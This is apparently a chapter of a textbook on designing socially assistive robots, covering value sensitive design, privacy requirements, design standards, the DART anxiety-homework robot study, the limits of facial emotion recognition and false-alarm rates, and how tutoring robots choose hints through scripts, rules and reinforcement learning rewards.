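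One group worked with occupational therapists and older people to develop guidelines for a robot that encourages exercise, deliberately ignoring what current robots can do. The main findings included the need for privacy, ease of use, respectful behaviour and, because opinions differed so much, personalisation.

Starting without a robot also has a drawback. Most people have never used one, so they may ask for something impossible or, like the focus groups who wanted a pet instead of Stretch, reject something they would later like. A sensible compromise is to hold the first sessions about the problem, with no robot in the room, and bring in prototypes afterwards. A laboratory with a grant to study one particular robot can still do this if it is willing to find out that its robot doesn't suit the problem.

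### Three kinds of investigation

Friedman and colleagues define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", which includes privacy, fairness and even morning tea. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, considers this too broad, because some people think it important to treat other races differently, and that doesn't make discrimination valuable. He thinks designers should look for values that people have good reason to hold, and should decide which those are by deliberating with others rather than alone.

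Value sensitive design combines three kinds of investigation. In conceptual investigations, designers work out who is affected, what a value means and how to weigh it against others. In empirical investigations, they study people through observation, interviews, surveys or experiments. In technical investigations, they study the technology, including how its existing features help or hinder a value and how a new design could support it.

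An early project on cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser to recognise the user, shows how these fit together. The researchers first divided informed consent into five criteria. A website must disclose the likely benefits and harms, and the user must understand them, be competent to decide, decide freely, and have a clear chance to accept or refuse. The researchers then examined how two leading browsers had changed between 1995 and 1999. Both had improved, but they still accepted every cookie by default and didn't explain the potential harms.

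The researchers next redesigned the Mozilla browser so that each new cookie appeared in a sidebar, where the user could click on it to learn more or manage it. Evaluations during this work led them to revise the concept they had started with by adding a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face constant requests for consent soon accept or refuse without thinking. Similarly, a robot that asked a resident's permission before every recording could nominally meet the original five criteria, yet lead her to say yes just to stop the requests.

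### From privacy to a camera shutter

Van de Poel's values hierarchy helps engineers turn values into design requirements. Values are at the top, more specific norms are in the middle, and design requirements are at the bottom. Suppose a team is designing a care home robot with a camera and wants to protect residents' privacy. It adopts the norm "no recording without the resident's knowledge" and derives requirements for a hardware shutter, a visible indicator light and a limit on storage.

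These requirements still need to be precise enough to test. The team might specify that the resident can close the shutter with one hand and that the closed shutter blocks the lens completely, whatever the software is doing. The light could share a circuit with the camera, so that no software fault can turn on the camera without the light. The robot could delete every recording after 24 hours. A tester could check all of this in a couple of days.

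Van de Poel suggests also reading the hierarchy from the bottom up, asking what each requirement is for, which exposes several gaps. The resident learns nothing from the storage limit, so the limit can't serve a norm about her knowledge. Van de Poel describes three conceptions of privacy: secrecy, where a system should collect little and delete it soon; control, where people decide what to share and with whom; and contextual integrity, where information should go only where it is appropriate, such as from a patient to a doctor but not to an employer. The storage limit serves secrecy and needs its own norm, perhaps that the robot keeps no recording for longer than its purpose requires. Under the control conception, the norm about the resident's knowledge is too weak, since she can know that a robot is recording her and have no way to refuse.

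A resident with dementia may also not understand that the light means they are being recorded. The team could require that residents can say what the light is for when asked, and could keep the camera off by default for anyone who can't. The norm also doesn't cover the roommate or the grandchild, and the shutter doesn't stop the microphone from picking up sound.

Van de Poel notes that people saw Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera, as an intrusion even when it was not recording. So an unlit recording light might not reassure a resident who is getting dressed, but a visibly closed shutter probably would.

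A closed shutter also stops the robot from seeing a fall. Van de Poel lists several ways to deal with such conflicts, including setting a minimum level for each value, looking for another adequate way to specify one of them, and inventing a design that avoids the conflict. A bed sensor, for example, could report that someone has got up at night without filming her. For conflicts between people, value sensitive design distinguishes between dams and flows. Designers should avoid dams, which are features that some stakeholders strongly oppose, and should usually include flows, which are features that nearly everyone wants. Negotiation is another option, but van de Poel warns that the outcome may reflect the views of the most powerful. In a care home, the manager who pays for the robot has more influence than the resident whose bedroom it enters.

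### What the standards add

Two international standards formalise parts of this work. The 2019 edition of ISO 9241-210, the standard for human-centred design, is still current. It covers resolving trade-offs between requirements and, under evaluation, long-term monitoring, which teams easily forget once a product has shipped. Its stated scope doesn't cover methods in detail, or health and safety. A companion standard from 2026, ISO 9241-222, helps organisations assess their own human-centred design.

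IEEE 7000, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, deals with ethical values. The IEEE (2021) edition remains active, and its working group is not revising it. The international standards bodies adopted the same text as part 7000 of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). The standard's main addition is traceability, a written trail from each value to the requirements and design features that serve it. If someone later proposes leaving out the recording light to save money, the team can look up which norm that would break.

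Both standards are voluntary, and a complete record does not guarantee that the starting values reflect what residents need. A company could document every step from a list of values that it drew up without asking them. According to the introduction to IEEE 7000, the process works best where senior managers take responsibility for it and allow enough time.

### DART: from design sessions to students' homes

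A project at the University of Southern California shows how a team does this work and what it leaves out. In *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026) describe a system that helps anxious students with homework from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Between sessions, patients might practise breathing exercises, or write down a worry and question it. The system uses a version of Blossom, the small robot with a crocheted skin, that costs about $400.

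The team first held design sessions with 15 students who had raised anxiety and 15 therapists who use CBT, in groups of up to four. Participants saw an early version of the system and discussed how it should behave. They liked Blossom's movements but found the constant motion and motor noise distracting, so the team reduced the swivelling and added a control for expressiveness. They disagreed about voices, so users can now choose from three and adjust the volume. The robot's scripted replies sounded stiff, so the team rewrote the language model's instructions to make replies shorter and more natural while still returning to the exercise. Several people wanted to pet the robot, so it now leans towards the hand that strokes it.

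The architecture has three parts because Blossom has no screen and only a small computer. A web page on the student's own laptop runs the session, shows instructions and collects typed answers. It sends the robot high-level commands, such as to say a sentence or nod, through a cloud service. Software on the robot turns these into movements and signals when it has finished, so that the page can move on. The cloud service also stores the student's progress and answers, and the system uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate dialogue. With this design, the team can change an exercise without recalling any robots. Even small preferences affected the engineering. A student who chooses green ears expects them to be green the next day, so the system has to store settings and pass them between devices.

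In the laboratory study, 103 people each spent about 90 minutes on three exercises, with the researcher outside the room. The 99 who answered every question on a standard usability questionnaire rated the system 78.89 out of 100 on average, which counts as good. Stress, anxiety and negative mood all fell during the session, and the drop in stress was large, at 1.4 standard deviations. But the study had no comparison group, and Kian and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply have relaxed as they got used to the room or answered the same questions again. The exercises might also have worked equally well on a laptop with no robot, which controlled trials would need to test.

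The complaints were more informative for the design than the scores. Sometimes Blossom finished speaking while the web page still showed it as talking, and people wondered whether they had missed something. The team improved the synchronisation and how the system recovers from such errors. Many participants also wanted to talk to Blossom instead of typing.

Four women then took the system home for six weeks, with four exercises each week. The usability score of 87.5 comes from three of them, who filled in the questionnaire after two weeks, so it doesn't measure how they felt by the end. All four ran into technical faults. Sessions failed to save, finished activities stayed marked as unfinished, and the robot sometimes failed to connect. The home study therefore added requirements that had not come up in the laboratory, such as reminders to charge the robot, clear instructions for restarting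 it, and ways for the researchers to diagnose faults remotely.

Speech input shows how what people want, what they need and what they get can differ. In the design sessions, some people wanted to speak to Blossom, while others valued typing because it gave them time to reflect, which the homework arguably requires. Everyone got typing, but people in both later studies asked for speech again, and the team has since added it as an option. Participants had also asked for a phone version, but the team didn't build one because the research required steady webcam recording, which phones couldn't reliably provide. That requirement served the researchers rather than the students. A good usability score doesn't show how students feel about the recording. Friedman and colleagues make the same point by imagining a system that questions people about their private lives to detect benefit fraud. Such a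 system could be very easy to use and still be unacceptable.

The City4Age criticism applies here too. The therapists also discussed the difficulties of supporting anxious students, but the students' design activities concerned how Blossom should behave. The students could therefore improve the robot, but could not easily conclude that they would rather have a good website. Kian and colleagues recommend comparing the system with a website alone, which would show whether including the robot was justified.

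### Whose needs get written down

A team can follow every step and still record somebody else's idea of what the user needs. Stereotypes of old age are a common cause. A designer who pictures older people as frail and lonely will specify fall alarms and conversation features, and may not think to ask whether they would like help running a choir.

Asking onlookers doesn't solve this. *Designing for Difference* (Livanec, Londoño et al., 2025) reports a study in which 112 people watched videos online of a person dressed as a robot helping various partners unpack their shopping. Viewers judged the robot's behaviour more sensitively when its partner was an older woman. This is useful evidence of what onlookers find acceptable, but the woman herself may disagree with them about how a robot should treat her. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) describes a better example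 from Canada, where the doctoral student Clara Xie is working with older people on what should happen to a companion robot, and the secrets it holds, after its owner dies. Designers who assume that older people are too delicate to discuss this would miss their views.

Relatives often speak for people with dementia, and they know things that no researcher could find out in a week, such as which songs a man loved or that he has always hated being touched. But they also want reassurance for themselves. When a daughter says that her father needs a camera in his bedroom, she may be describing her own need, which is real but different from his. His preferences still matter even if his competence to consent is in doubt. Ida, after all, helped to design her own robot. A team can offer simple choices between real objects, watch how the person reacts, and treat repeated refusal as evidence. It can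 also record who asked for each requirement. If every requirement about the father came from his daughter, the team still needs to find out what he wants.

A sharp dispute of this kind concerns robots for autistic children. Some of these robots train children to make eye contact, a goal that parents, therapists and researchers usually choose. Many autistic adults object to this goal because they find eye contact stressful. *Love, Joy, and Autism Robots* (2024), a review of earlier reviews, cites a 2017 study by Trevisan and colleagues of how autistic teenagers and adults describe eye contact. It also cites a Dutch research agenda that treats autistic adults, parents and legal representatives as separate interest groups, so researchers who ask only parents would miss the views of the other two.

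When researchers do ask autistic adults, they may hear about quite different needs. Zohar, Benhamou and Laban (2026), in *Co-Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults*, held a 90-minute online session with five of them. The difficulties they face include timing a conversation and working out what someone is implying. They wanted a private practice partner that they could configure themselves and that would make them more independent over time, rather than a companion or a robot to assist them in live conversations.

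Parents can reply that five adults who can join an online discussion don't represent a child who barely speaks, and that a child who never looks at anyone may miss what's going on and lose chances to make friends. These concerns are serious, but they are about understanding people and having friends, and eye contact is at most a means to both. The disagreement depends partly on whether eye contact helps the child or mainly makes other people more comfortable. A trial showing that a robot can increase eye contact would not show which is true.

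Training goals need the same bottom-up questioning as the recording light. The goal "looks at the robot's face for three seconds" probably appeals partly because it is easy to measure. "Can tell someone when a lesson has become too much" is harder to measure, but it is a skill the child can use.

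## Perceiving people: which signals to use and how far to trust them

A child can tell a tutoring robot that a lesson has become too much, perhaps by pressing a button, or the robot can try to infer this from a camera and a microphone. Sensing appeals to engineers because a very upset child may not manage to press anything. But it commits the team to a series of decisions, and good software can't make up for a bad early choice. The team must decide whether the robot needs to detect the child's state at all, which signal bears on it, who labels the examples the software learns from, and what the robot does when its estimate is uncertain.

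### What the robot needs to know

The team can check whether a robot needs a piece of information by writing down what the robot would do differently with it. If the robot would offer a break every ten minutes anyway, a distress detector is worth adding only if it improves the timing of those breaks. Often a simpler fact is enough. For example, to decide whether to repeat an instruction, the robot needs to know whether the child has answered, not whether she is bored.

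Once the team has settled on a state, it can compare the signals that might change along with it.

| Signal | What a sensor can measure | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Raised lip corners, lowered brows | People smile out of politeness and scowl when concentrating |
| Voice | Loudness, pitch, pauses | A cold or plain excitement can change all of these |
| Gaze | Where the head and eyes point | Some children listen better while looking away |
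| Posture | Leaning, slumping, fidgeting | The chair may be uncomfortable |
| Touch | Pressure, stroking, hitting | A hug and a shove can press equally hard |
| Words | What the person says or types | People play down distress, and some can't describe it |
| Task behaviour | Errors, response times, stopping | The exercise may be too hard, or so easy that it is dull |

Task behaviour is usually the best signal to start with. The robot already has the data, and three wrong answers in a row are a good reason to offer help, whatever the child feels. Speakers can choose what to reveal in words. The face has attracted much research and commercial interest, but also serious doubts.

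### Finding a smile and inferring happiness

Software that supposedly detects happiness finds a movement, such as raised lip corners, and treats it as a sign of happiness. Engineers can check fairly easily whether the software identifies the movement correctly by comparing its output with the judgement of trained coders. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), puts the accuracy of such software above 90% for well-lit laboratory photographs taken from the front. In a 2017 contest between 38 algorithms, accuracy fell below 83% on everyday pictures. Newer software probably does better, but it will still have trouble when a child turns away or covers her mouth.

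Barrett and colleagues call inferring an emotional state from a facial movement a reverse inference. Inferring happiness from a smile, for example, requires P(happy | smile), the probability that someone who is smiling is happy. Experiments often measure P(smile | happy) instead, by showing people something that should make them happy and watching their faces. The two probabilities can differ widely, because people also smile when they are nervous or being polite.

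In one experiment the review describes, researchers promised preschool children a gift for finishing a task and then gave them something disappointing, such as broken sunglasses. The children smiled and thanked the adult, but many also looked down, slumped their shoulders and made negative remarks about the gift. A robot that checked only for a smile would record that they liked the gift.

### How often angry people scowl

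Barrett and colleagues set four tests for treating a facial movement as the expression of an emotion. For a scowl to express anger, people must usually scowl when they are angry (reliability) and rarely scowl when they aren't (specificity). Both patterns must hold across different studies and populations (generalisability), and independent evidence must show that the people scowling are angry (validity). They count rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

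The review draws on a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the expected facial expression in 22% of emotional events on average, and in 11% to 35% for individual emotions. For anger, Lisa Feldman Barrett gives a figure of about 25% in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, while Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30% for adults in urban cultures. Both figures are in the weak range for reliability. A robot that relied on scowls to detect anger would miss at least two thirds of the moments when its user was angry.

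Much less is known about specificity, because most studies don't report how often people make the face without feeling the emotion. One known failure involves a smile that raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, which psychologists have long associated with genuine happiness. When researchers watched judo fighters who had just won their matches, only 8 of 55 smiled this way, and all eight were interacting with someone. In a second study, 25 of 119 did. Facing an audience predicted the smile better than the winner's reported happiness did.

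The evidence on how facial expressions vary across cultures has large gaps. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured how people in small, remote communities spontaneously move their faces during emotional events. There is some evidence about how such people interpret faces. For example, Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea reliably took the wide-eyed gasp that Westerners associate with fear as a sign of threat or anger.

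Validity is the hardest test because nobody has a measure of emotion that is free of human judgement. How much people sweat can rise, fall or stay the same when they are angry, so a wristband that records sweating does not provide the measure engineers sometimes hope for.

Laboratory experiments may provoke only weak emotions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by using 604 photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a biker watching someone reverse a Porsche into his Harley. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers also judged the faces differently when they knew the scenario. Barrett was one of the researchers, so the study isn't an independent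 check on the review, and still photographs leave out movement. But actors have good reason to make an emotion obvious, and they still didn't use one standard face for each.

### The case for reading expressions

Barrett's critics object that six emotions are too few. *Mapping the Passions* (2019), a reply in the same journal issue by Alan Cowen and three other psychologists, argues that people distinguish dozens of emotions in the face, body and voice. It concludes that testing six emotions and their standard faces doesn't establish what expressions can reveal in general. This is reasonable, because failing to find a standard face for sadness doesn't show that an embarrassed smile carries no information.

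The critics have since collected far more data. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, gathered 45,231 webcam recordings of people, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, reacting to 2,185 short videos of things such as births, accidents and practical jokes. Participants also reported what they felt. When the researchers averaged many Americans' facial reactions to a video, they could predict the average American's reported feelings with a correlation of 0.70. In Japan the correlation was 0.80. These results show that faces carry a lot of emotional information.

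The correlation for a single person's face, however, was only 0.26 in the United States, which accounts for about 7% of the variation, and 0.14 in Japan. A film studio that shows a comedy to 200 people can use the average, but a robot usually has only one face to use.

Two features of the study make it hard to apply these numbers directly to a robot. The researchers used each face to predict how people in general felt about the video, and a person's face may predict their own feelings better than other people's. On the other hand, the researchers had asked participants to react expressively because some people in early trials had held back, and users at home may hold back too. Cowen also works for Hume AI, a company that sells software for measuring expressions, which is a reason to want independent replications.

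Part of the dispute comes from mixing up different questions. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) separates how people move their faces, how accurately observers infer the feeling behind a face, and how observers respond to its outward appearance. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found very similar meanings across cultures for 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression, which is good evidence that people widely share ideas about what faces mean but doesn't show that someone making the face has the feeling.

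Researchers also disagree about method. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* describes an objection from Barrett and colleagues that the statistics in an earlier study by Cowen's group favoured finding the emotion categories the researchers had started with. But the two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Barrett and colleagues think it may be possible to identify emotions by combining many weak signals and studying one person at a time across many situations. Neither side has shown that a robot can tell how someone feels from a single look at their face.

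### Engagement in children's homes

Learning about one person at a time has had some success in detecting engagement, a less ambitious target than emotion. For *Modeling engagement in long-term, in-home socially assistive robot interventions* (2020), Jain and colleagues placed robots in the homes of seven autistic children for about a month. The children played maths games while the system recorded video, sound and their performance. Annotators labelled when each child was engaged, and the researchers trained some models on other children's data and others on the early part of the same child's data.

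The models scored about 90%, an advance given that homes are noisy and badly lit, and siblings wander in. This figure is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen engaged moment as more engaged than a randomly chosen disengaged one, so guessing would score 50%. It doesn't mean that nine out of ten alerts would be correct. The researchers also calculated it afterwards from recordings, and seven children are too few to show how well the method would work for a new child.

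Since then, researchers have increasingly tried general-purpose models, which need no training on the particular child.

### What accuracy means when experts disagree

Software trained on labelled examples reproduces the habits of whoever labelled them. The child's mother may know that humming means he has had enough, while a stranger labelling the same video may think he is content. The child could label his own recordings, but some people find it hard to put their feelings into words. Labellers' standards can also shift with what they have seen. In one experiment that Barrett and colleagues cite, people who had seen many scowling faces needed a stronger scowl before they called a face "upset".

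Even psychology experts can disagree about which emotions a face shows. The EmoNet-Face-HQ benchmark contains 2,500 computer-generated portraits, and four psychology experts rated each one for 40 emotions on a scale from 0 (absent) to 7. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) shows one portrait that the experts rated 7, 0, 0 and 3 for relief.

Hallmen and colleagues measure agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so ratings of 7 and 0 count 49 times as heavily as ratings of 4 and 3. The average kappa for two experts was 0.20 across all 40 emotions and 0.47 across the five with the most agreement, such as anger and amusement. Because raters seldom mark any given emotion as present, kappa can be low even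 when they mostly agree, but these experts clearly differed a great deal.

"Accuracy" is ambiguous when the people labelling the data disagree. If two therapists label 100 clips of a child as distressed or not and agree on 80, a model that copies the first therapist perfectly is 100% accurate by her labels and 80% accurate by her colleague's. Neither number measures how often the child was distressed. If the team keeps only the 80 clips on which the therapists agreed, the score will look better because the hard cases have been removed.

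A clearer approach is to compare how well a model agrees with one expert with how well a second expert agrees with the first. A model that agrees at least as well as the second expert can stand in for another expert's opinion, but not for knowledge of what the person feels. The people in EmoNet-Face-HQ's portraits don't exist, so there are no real feelings to check the labels against.

### What the 2026 studies found

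Two recent papers seem to disagree about whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images or video, can recognise emotions. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests on two sets of video clips, scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or reports false ones. On clips with 11 possible labels, the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.38, and the better of two specialist classifiers scored 0.40. On clips with seven labels, Gemini scored 0.60 and the specialist 0.57. The specialists struggled too, so the paper's title is a little unfair to general models.

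Scores varied widely between emotions. Gemini scored 0.60 for happiness, 0.26 for disappointment and only 0.09 for helplessness. The models often labelled disappointed people as sad but rarely labelled sad people as disappointed, which suggests they fall back on common labels. They also scored higher for emotions whose names appear more often in books. Frequency in books is only a rough guide to their training data, but specialist classifiers trained on unbalanced data had the same weakness, and training on equal numbers of examples of each emotion reduced it.

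The general models also made little use of the order of events. When the researchers shuffled the frames of each video, the specialists' scores fell by 15% to 16%, while most of the general models' scores hardly changed. A tutoring robot with this weakness could confuse a child who is calming down with one who is becoming upset. The researchers tried supplying more frames to two models, but both did worse above about five frames per second. All the general models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

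Hallmen and colleagues argue in the October paper that some tests have made these models look worse than they are. The EmoNet-Face-HQ paper had concluded that general models were, on average, hardly better than guessing. But one of its prompts required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that found three had to make up the other 22. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a kappa of about zero with that prompt and 0.43 with another that had no such requirement.

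Hallmen and colleagues then asked eleven smaller models a separate question about each emotion, such as "Does this face express anger?" They recorded the probability the model assigned to "yes" instead of using its written answer. On the five emotions with the most expert agreement, this raised the average kappa from 0.43 to 0.55, and every model now agreed with an individual expert more closely than a second expert did. About half of the gain came from asking about one emotion at a time and half from using the probability.

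Only one of the eleven models clearly beat the average of three experts, a stricter standard than beating a second expert. The method adjusts the models' scores to match how experts use the scale, and without this adjustment only two models clearly beat a second expert. On real photographs of people posing six expressions, the new method improved accuracy by just three percentage points, and the average gain disappeared when the researchers left out the neutral faces.

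The two papers are compatible, since one mainly shows weaknesses with video and rare emotions, while the other shows that bad questions can make a model seem less capable with still faces than it is. An engineer should therefore try asking one question at a time before rejecting a general model or paying to train a special one. Keeping the probability also lets the team choose how high it must be before the robot acts. But a better score on either test would still only mean closer agreement with human labels, which might not match what the child feels.

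### Age, culture and disability

Models that recognise emotion can be less accurate for some groups than for others. Cowen and colleagues found that models trained on Americans did worse on Japanese participants, and vice versa. Japanese participants showed many emotions, including joy and disgust, much less intensely, and adjusting for this difference greatly improved the predictions. A robot might make a similar adjustment by learning how expressive its user normally is. However, the study had only 61 Japanese participants, and raters in the United States judged the emotions in everyone's recordings, so the results partly reflect how Americans read Japanese faces.

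Age matters because faces change as people grow older. Barrett and colleagues mention a study that compared 19 proposed infant expressions of negative emotion with the adult versions and found that only three were the same. In older people, deep lines around the mouth can look like a frown. A team that trains a robot's software on students and sells the robot to care homes has not tested it on the people who will use it.

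Disability can make a person's face an unreliable guide to their feelings. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face, so someone enjoying a conversation may look bored. A stroke can weaken one side of the mouth and distort a smile. For autistic children, the risk of misreading is greatest with gaze, because a system that treats looking away as disengagement could interrupt a child who is listening carefully.

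An overall score can hide all of this. If a detector is right 90% of the time for 90 users and 50% of the time for another 10, its average accuracy is still 86%. The team should report errors separately for each group that will use the robot. If the team has too few people from a group to do this, it doesn't know whether the detector works for them and shouldn't let the robot rely on the detector.

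### How many alarms are right

Even if a detector works equally well for everyone, most of its alarms can be false. In the tutoring robot example, if the child is distressed in 50 of 1,000 moments, a detector that catches 80% of those moments and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others will give 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

The child is distressed in 50 moments, and the detector catches 40 of them. In the remaining 950 moments it raises 95 false alarms. That makes 135 alarms, of which 40 are right, or about 30%. The same calculation in terms of probabilities is:

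P(distress | alarm) = (0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

Calm moments are 19 times as common as distressed ones, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. If each moment lasts ten seconds, the 1,000 moments add up to just under three hours, and the robot raises a false alarm about every 105 seconds.

Overall accuracy does not show this. The detector is right in 895 of the 1,000 moments, but one that never raised an alarm would be right in 950.

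If the detector raised false alarms in only 1% of calm moments, there would be about 10 instead of 95, and about 81% of all alarms would be right. The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to require a higher probability before the robot reacts, but that usually means missing more distress. If the share of distressed moments it caught fell from 80% to 50%, about 72% of alarms would still be right, but the robot would miss 25 of the 50 distressed moments instead of 10.

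The share of alarms that are right also depends on how often the child is distressed. With the original detector and a child who is distressed in only 1% of moments, fewer than 8% of alarms would be right. A team that tests its robot in difficult lessons, where distress is common, will therefore overestimate how well it will work in easy ones. Waiting for two alarms in a row may not help much, because a child who scowls when she concentrates will probably still be scowling ten seconds later.

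### Responding to an uncertain signal

A detector whose alarms are right 30% of the time can still be useful if the response is mild enough. With 40 correct alarms for every 95 false ones, responding does more good than harm only if the harm of a needless response is less than about 42% of the benefit of a needed one. Speaking more quietly or switching to an easier exercise might meet this condition, because if the child was fine, she loses very little and the robot can easily switch back.

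Neither phoning her parents nor ending the lesson would pass. Writing "distressed" in her record is hard to undo, because a therapist who reads it months later may take it as fact. If the team needs a record, it can store what the sensor measured, such as "lowered brows for 20 seconds", and what happened next.

When the robot is unsure, it can also ask. "Would you like a break?" lets the child correct it and practise telling someone when a lesson has become too much. But with 135 alarms in under three hours, asking at every alarm would mean a question every 74 seconds, and the child might soon answer as automatically as web users answer cookie requests. The team could limit the robot to one question every ten minutes and make "no" as easy to answer as "yes". For a child who doesn't speak, the robot could offer two picture cards.

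A team should leave the sensor out when every useful response would do harm if the alarm were false, or when the team can't test the detector on the people who will use it. A camera also records anyone who walks past, and some laws restrict emotion recognition in places such as schools. The team could compare the detector with a robot that offers regular breaks and has a large stop button. If children do just as well with the simpler robot, the camera isn't worth including. Even if the detector does better, the robot should keep the button, because the detector misses ten of the fifty distressed moments and the child may be able to report some of those by pressing it.

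## Responding to people: what to optimise and who stays in control

When the tutoring robot estimates that a child is stuck on a sum, it could give a hint, wait, switch to an easier exercise or call an adult. Engineers must decide how the robot chooses between these actions and who can overrule it. If the robot learns from experience, they must also define success, and a careless definition can produce a robot that keeps children happy while they learn less.

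### Scripts and rules

The simplest method is a fixed script. For example, the robot asks a question, waits ten seconds and moves on, whoever the user is. A script needs no data about the user, only an expert who can write a good lesson, and a therapist can read every line before a child hears it. The script fails when someone does something the writer didn't foresee, such as asking what a word means.

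Rules let the robot respond to what the person does. A common one in teaching and therapy is graded prompting, also called graded cueing, in which the robot gives the least help that works and adds more only if the person is still stuck. Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism*, describe Kiwi, a robot that played maths games on a tablet with autistic children. If a child put only three "energy crystals" into a box that needed five, Kiwi could respond at one of five levels:

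1. Repeat the goal, which is five crystals in the box.
2. Suggest a method, such as counting aloud while moving each crystal.
3. Point out the error, which is that the box has too few.
4. Explain that the box has three crystals and needs two more.
5. Move on to something else.

A basic rule would start at the first level and go up one after each mistake. It needs a record of right and wrong answers, and an expert to write the hints and decide when to move up.

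Users can exploit such a rule by guessing until the robot gives them the answer. *The Help Tutor* (Roll, Aleven and McLaren) cites research on tutoring software in which 30% of students' actions were rapid requests for one hint after another, with too little time to read them. Other students avoid help that they need. In *Shaping productive help-seeking behavior during robot-child tutoring interactions* (2016), 29 children each worked on fractions with a robot over four sessions. The robot tried to correct both habits in one group only, and those children's habits and test scores improved more than the control group's.

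A rule can also lead to the wrong conclusion about a mistake, because a child who can add may still get a sum wrong if her attention wanders. Bayesian knowledge tracing, a statistical method that Clabaugh and colleagues describe, allows for this by including the probability that someone who has the skill will make a mistake and the probability that someone who lacks it will guess correctly.

Suppose the robot starts with a 50% estimate that a child can add, and a child who can't add has a 20% chance of guessing correctly. If children who can add answer wrongly 10% of the time, one wrong answer lowers the estimate to 11%. If they answer wrongly 30% of the time, the estimate falls only to 27%. Engineers need earlier answers from similar children to set these numbers. If the answers come from children who concentrate easily, the robot will underrate a child who doesn't and give her work that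 is too easy.

### Policies that learn from one user

A policy specifies which action to take in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the system develops its policy by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a score called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that have earned higher rewards. A robot that learns this way from its user has to make some of its mistakes on the person it is supposed to help.

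Kiwi spent about a month in each of the homes of 17 autistic children aged three to seven. It chose among five difficulty levels for each of ten games, so it had 50 combinations to learn about. The reward was equal to the difficulty level if the child made five mistakes or fewer, and to the negative of that level if the child made more. Kiwi's choice of level began to settle only after more than 100 games, or about ten sessions, even though the system started with data from 31 typically developing preschool children.

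Children who needed easy games had to play many hard ones. Among the seven children with usable video, those who needed easier games were less engaged. Clabaugh and colleagues suspect that the slow adjustment of difficulty lowered their engagement, but these children may also have found the games less interesting from the start.

Kiwi learned how explicit its hints should be much faster, within 25 to 50 mistakes or requests for help. The reward for hints was:

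R = 5 − f ÷ (m + h + 1)

Here f is the level of the hint (1 to 4), m is the number of mistakes and h is the number of requests for help. If the child made more than five mistakes, the reward lost the 5. By this formula, the vaguest hint followed by five mistakes scores about 4.8, while the most explicit hint followed by one mistake scores 3. A robot that learns from these scores will tend to let a child struggle as long as she stays within five mistakes. That might suit a child who enjoys puzzles but upset one who hates being wrong, and the formula has no term for distress.

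*A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* (Park, Grover and colleagues, 2019) describes similar trouble collecting enough data. A robot, Tega, swapped stories with children aged four to six who were learning English or growing up bilingual. It learned a separate policy for each of 22 children, with 120 combinations of situation and action. By the end, it had tried each combination fewer than four times on average, and the policies had not settled after eight sessions. These children still learned more words than a group whose robot followed a fixed curriculum, so an unfinished policy can be useful.

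Misreading a child's feelings is more serious for a learning robot than for one that follows fixed rules, because the mistake affects the learning robot's later behaviour as well as its immediate response. *Personalized Behaviour Models* (2022), a survey of robots for autism therapy, warns that a system that learns from estimates of autistic children's emotions may learn a poor policy, because these children often have difficulty expressing emotions.

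### Conversation from a language model

A large language model can reply to almost anything a user says without first learning from that user. Matarić told Communications of the ACM that engineers no longer have to write dialogue trees, the branching scripts that earlier talking robots followed. Instead, they write instructions for the model and may add notes from previous sessions. But nobody can read every reply in advance, and a model can give bad advice fluently or follow an interesting remark and lose track of the exercise.

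Engineers can combine these methods. A script could fix the steps of an exercise, a graded-prompting rule could set how much help to give, and a language model could word the hint. If the child complains that the hint gave away the answer, the team knows which part to check.

### The weight on engagement

A learning robot needs a single number for comparing its actions. One way to combine engagement and learning is a weighted average:

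R = wE + (1 − w)L

R is the reward, E is engagement and L is learning. E, L and the weight w all range from 0 to 1, and w determines how much engagement counts.

When the child gets stuck, the robot can give her a hint at once or wait while she tries again. Suppose an instant hint gives an engagement of 0.9, because she likes getting on with the game, but a learning score of only 0.5, because she does less of the thinking. Waiting gives 0.7 for engagement and 0.8 for learning. The two rewards are:

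Instant hint: 0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.4w

Waiting: 0.7w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.1w

Waiting and giving an instant hint score the same when w is 0.6, and above that the system gives instant hints. At w = 0.5, waiting scores 0.75 and an instant hint scores 0.70. At w = 0.7, the instant hint scores higher, 0.78 to 0.73, and the child's learning drops from 0.8 to 0.5. A tester could find no fault in the robot. Its average reward has risen from 0.75 to 0.78, so a team that watched only the reward would think the robot had improved.

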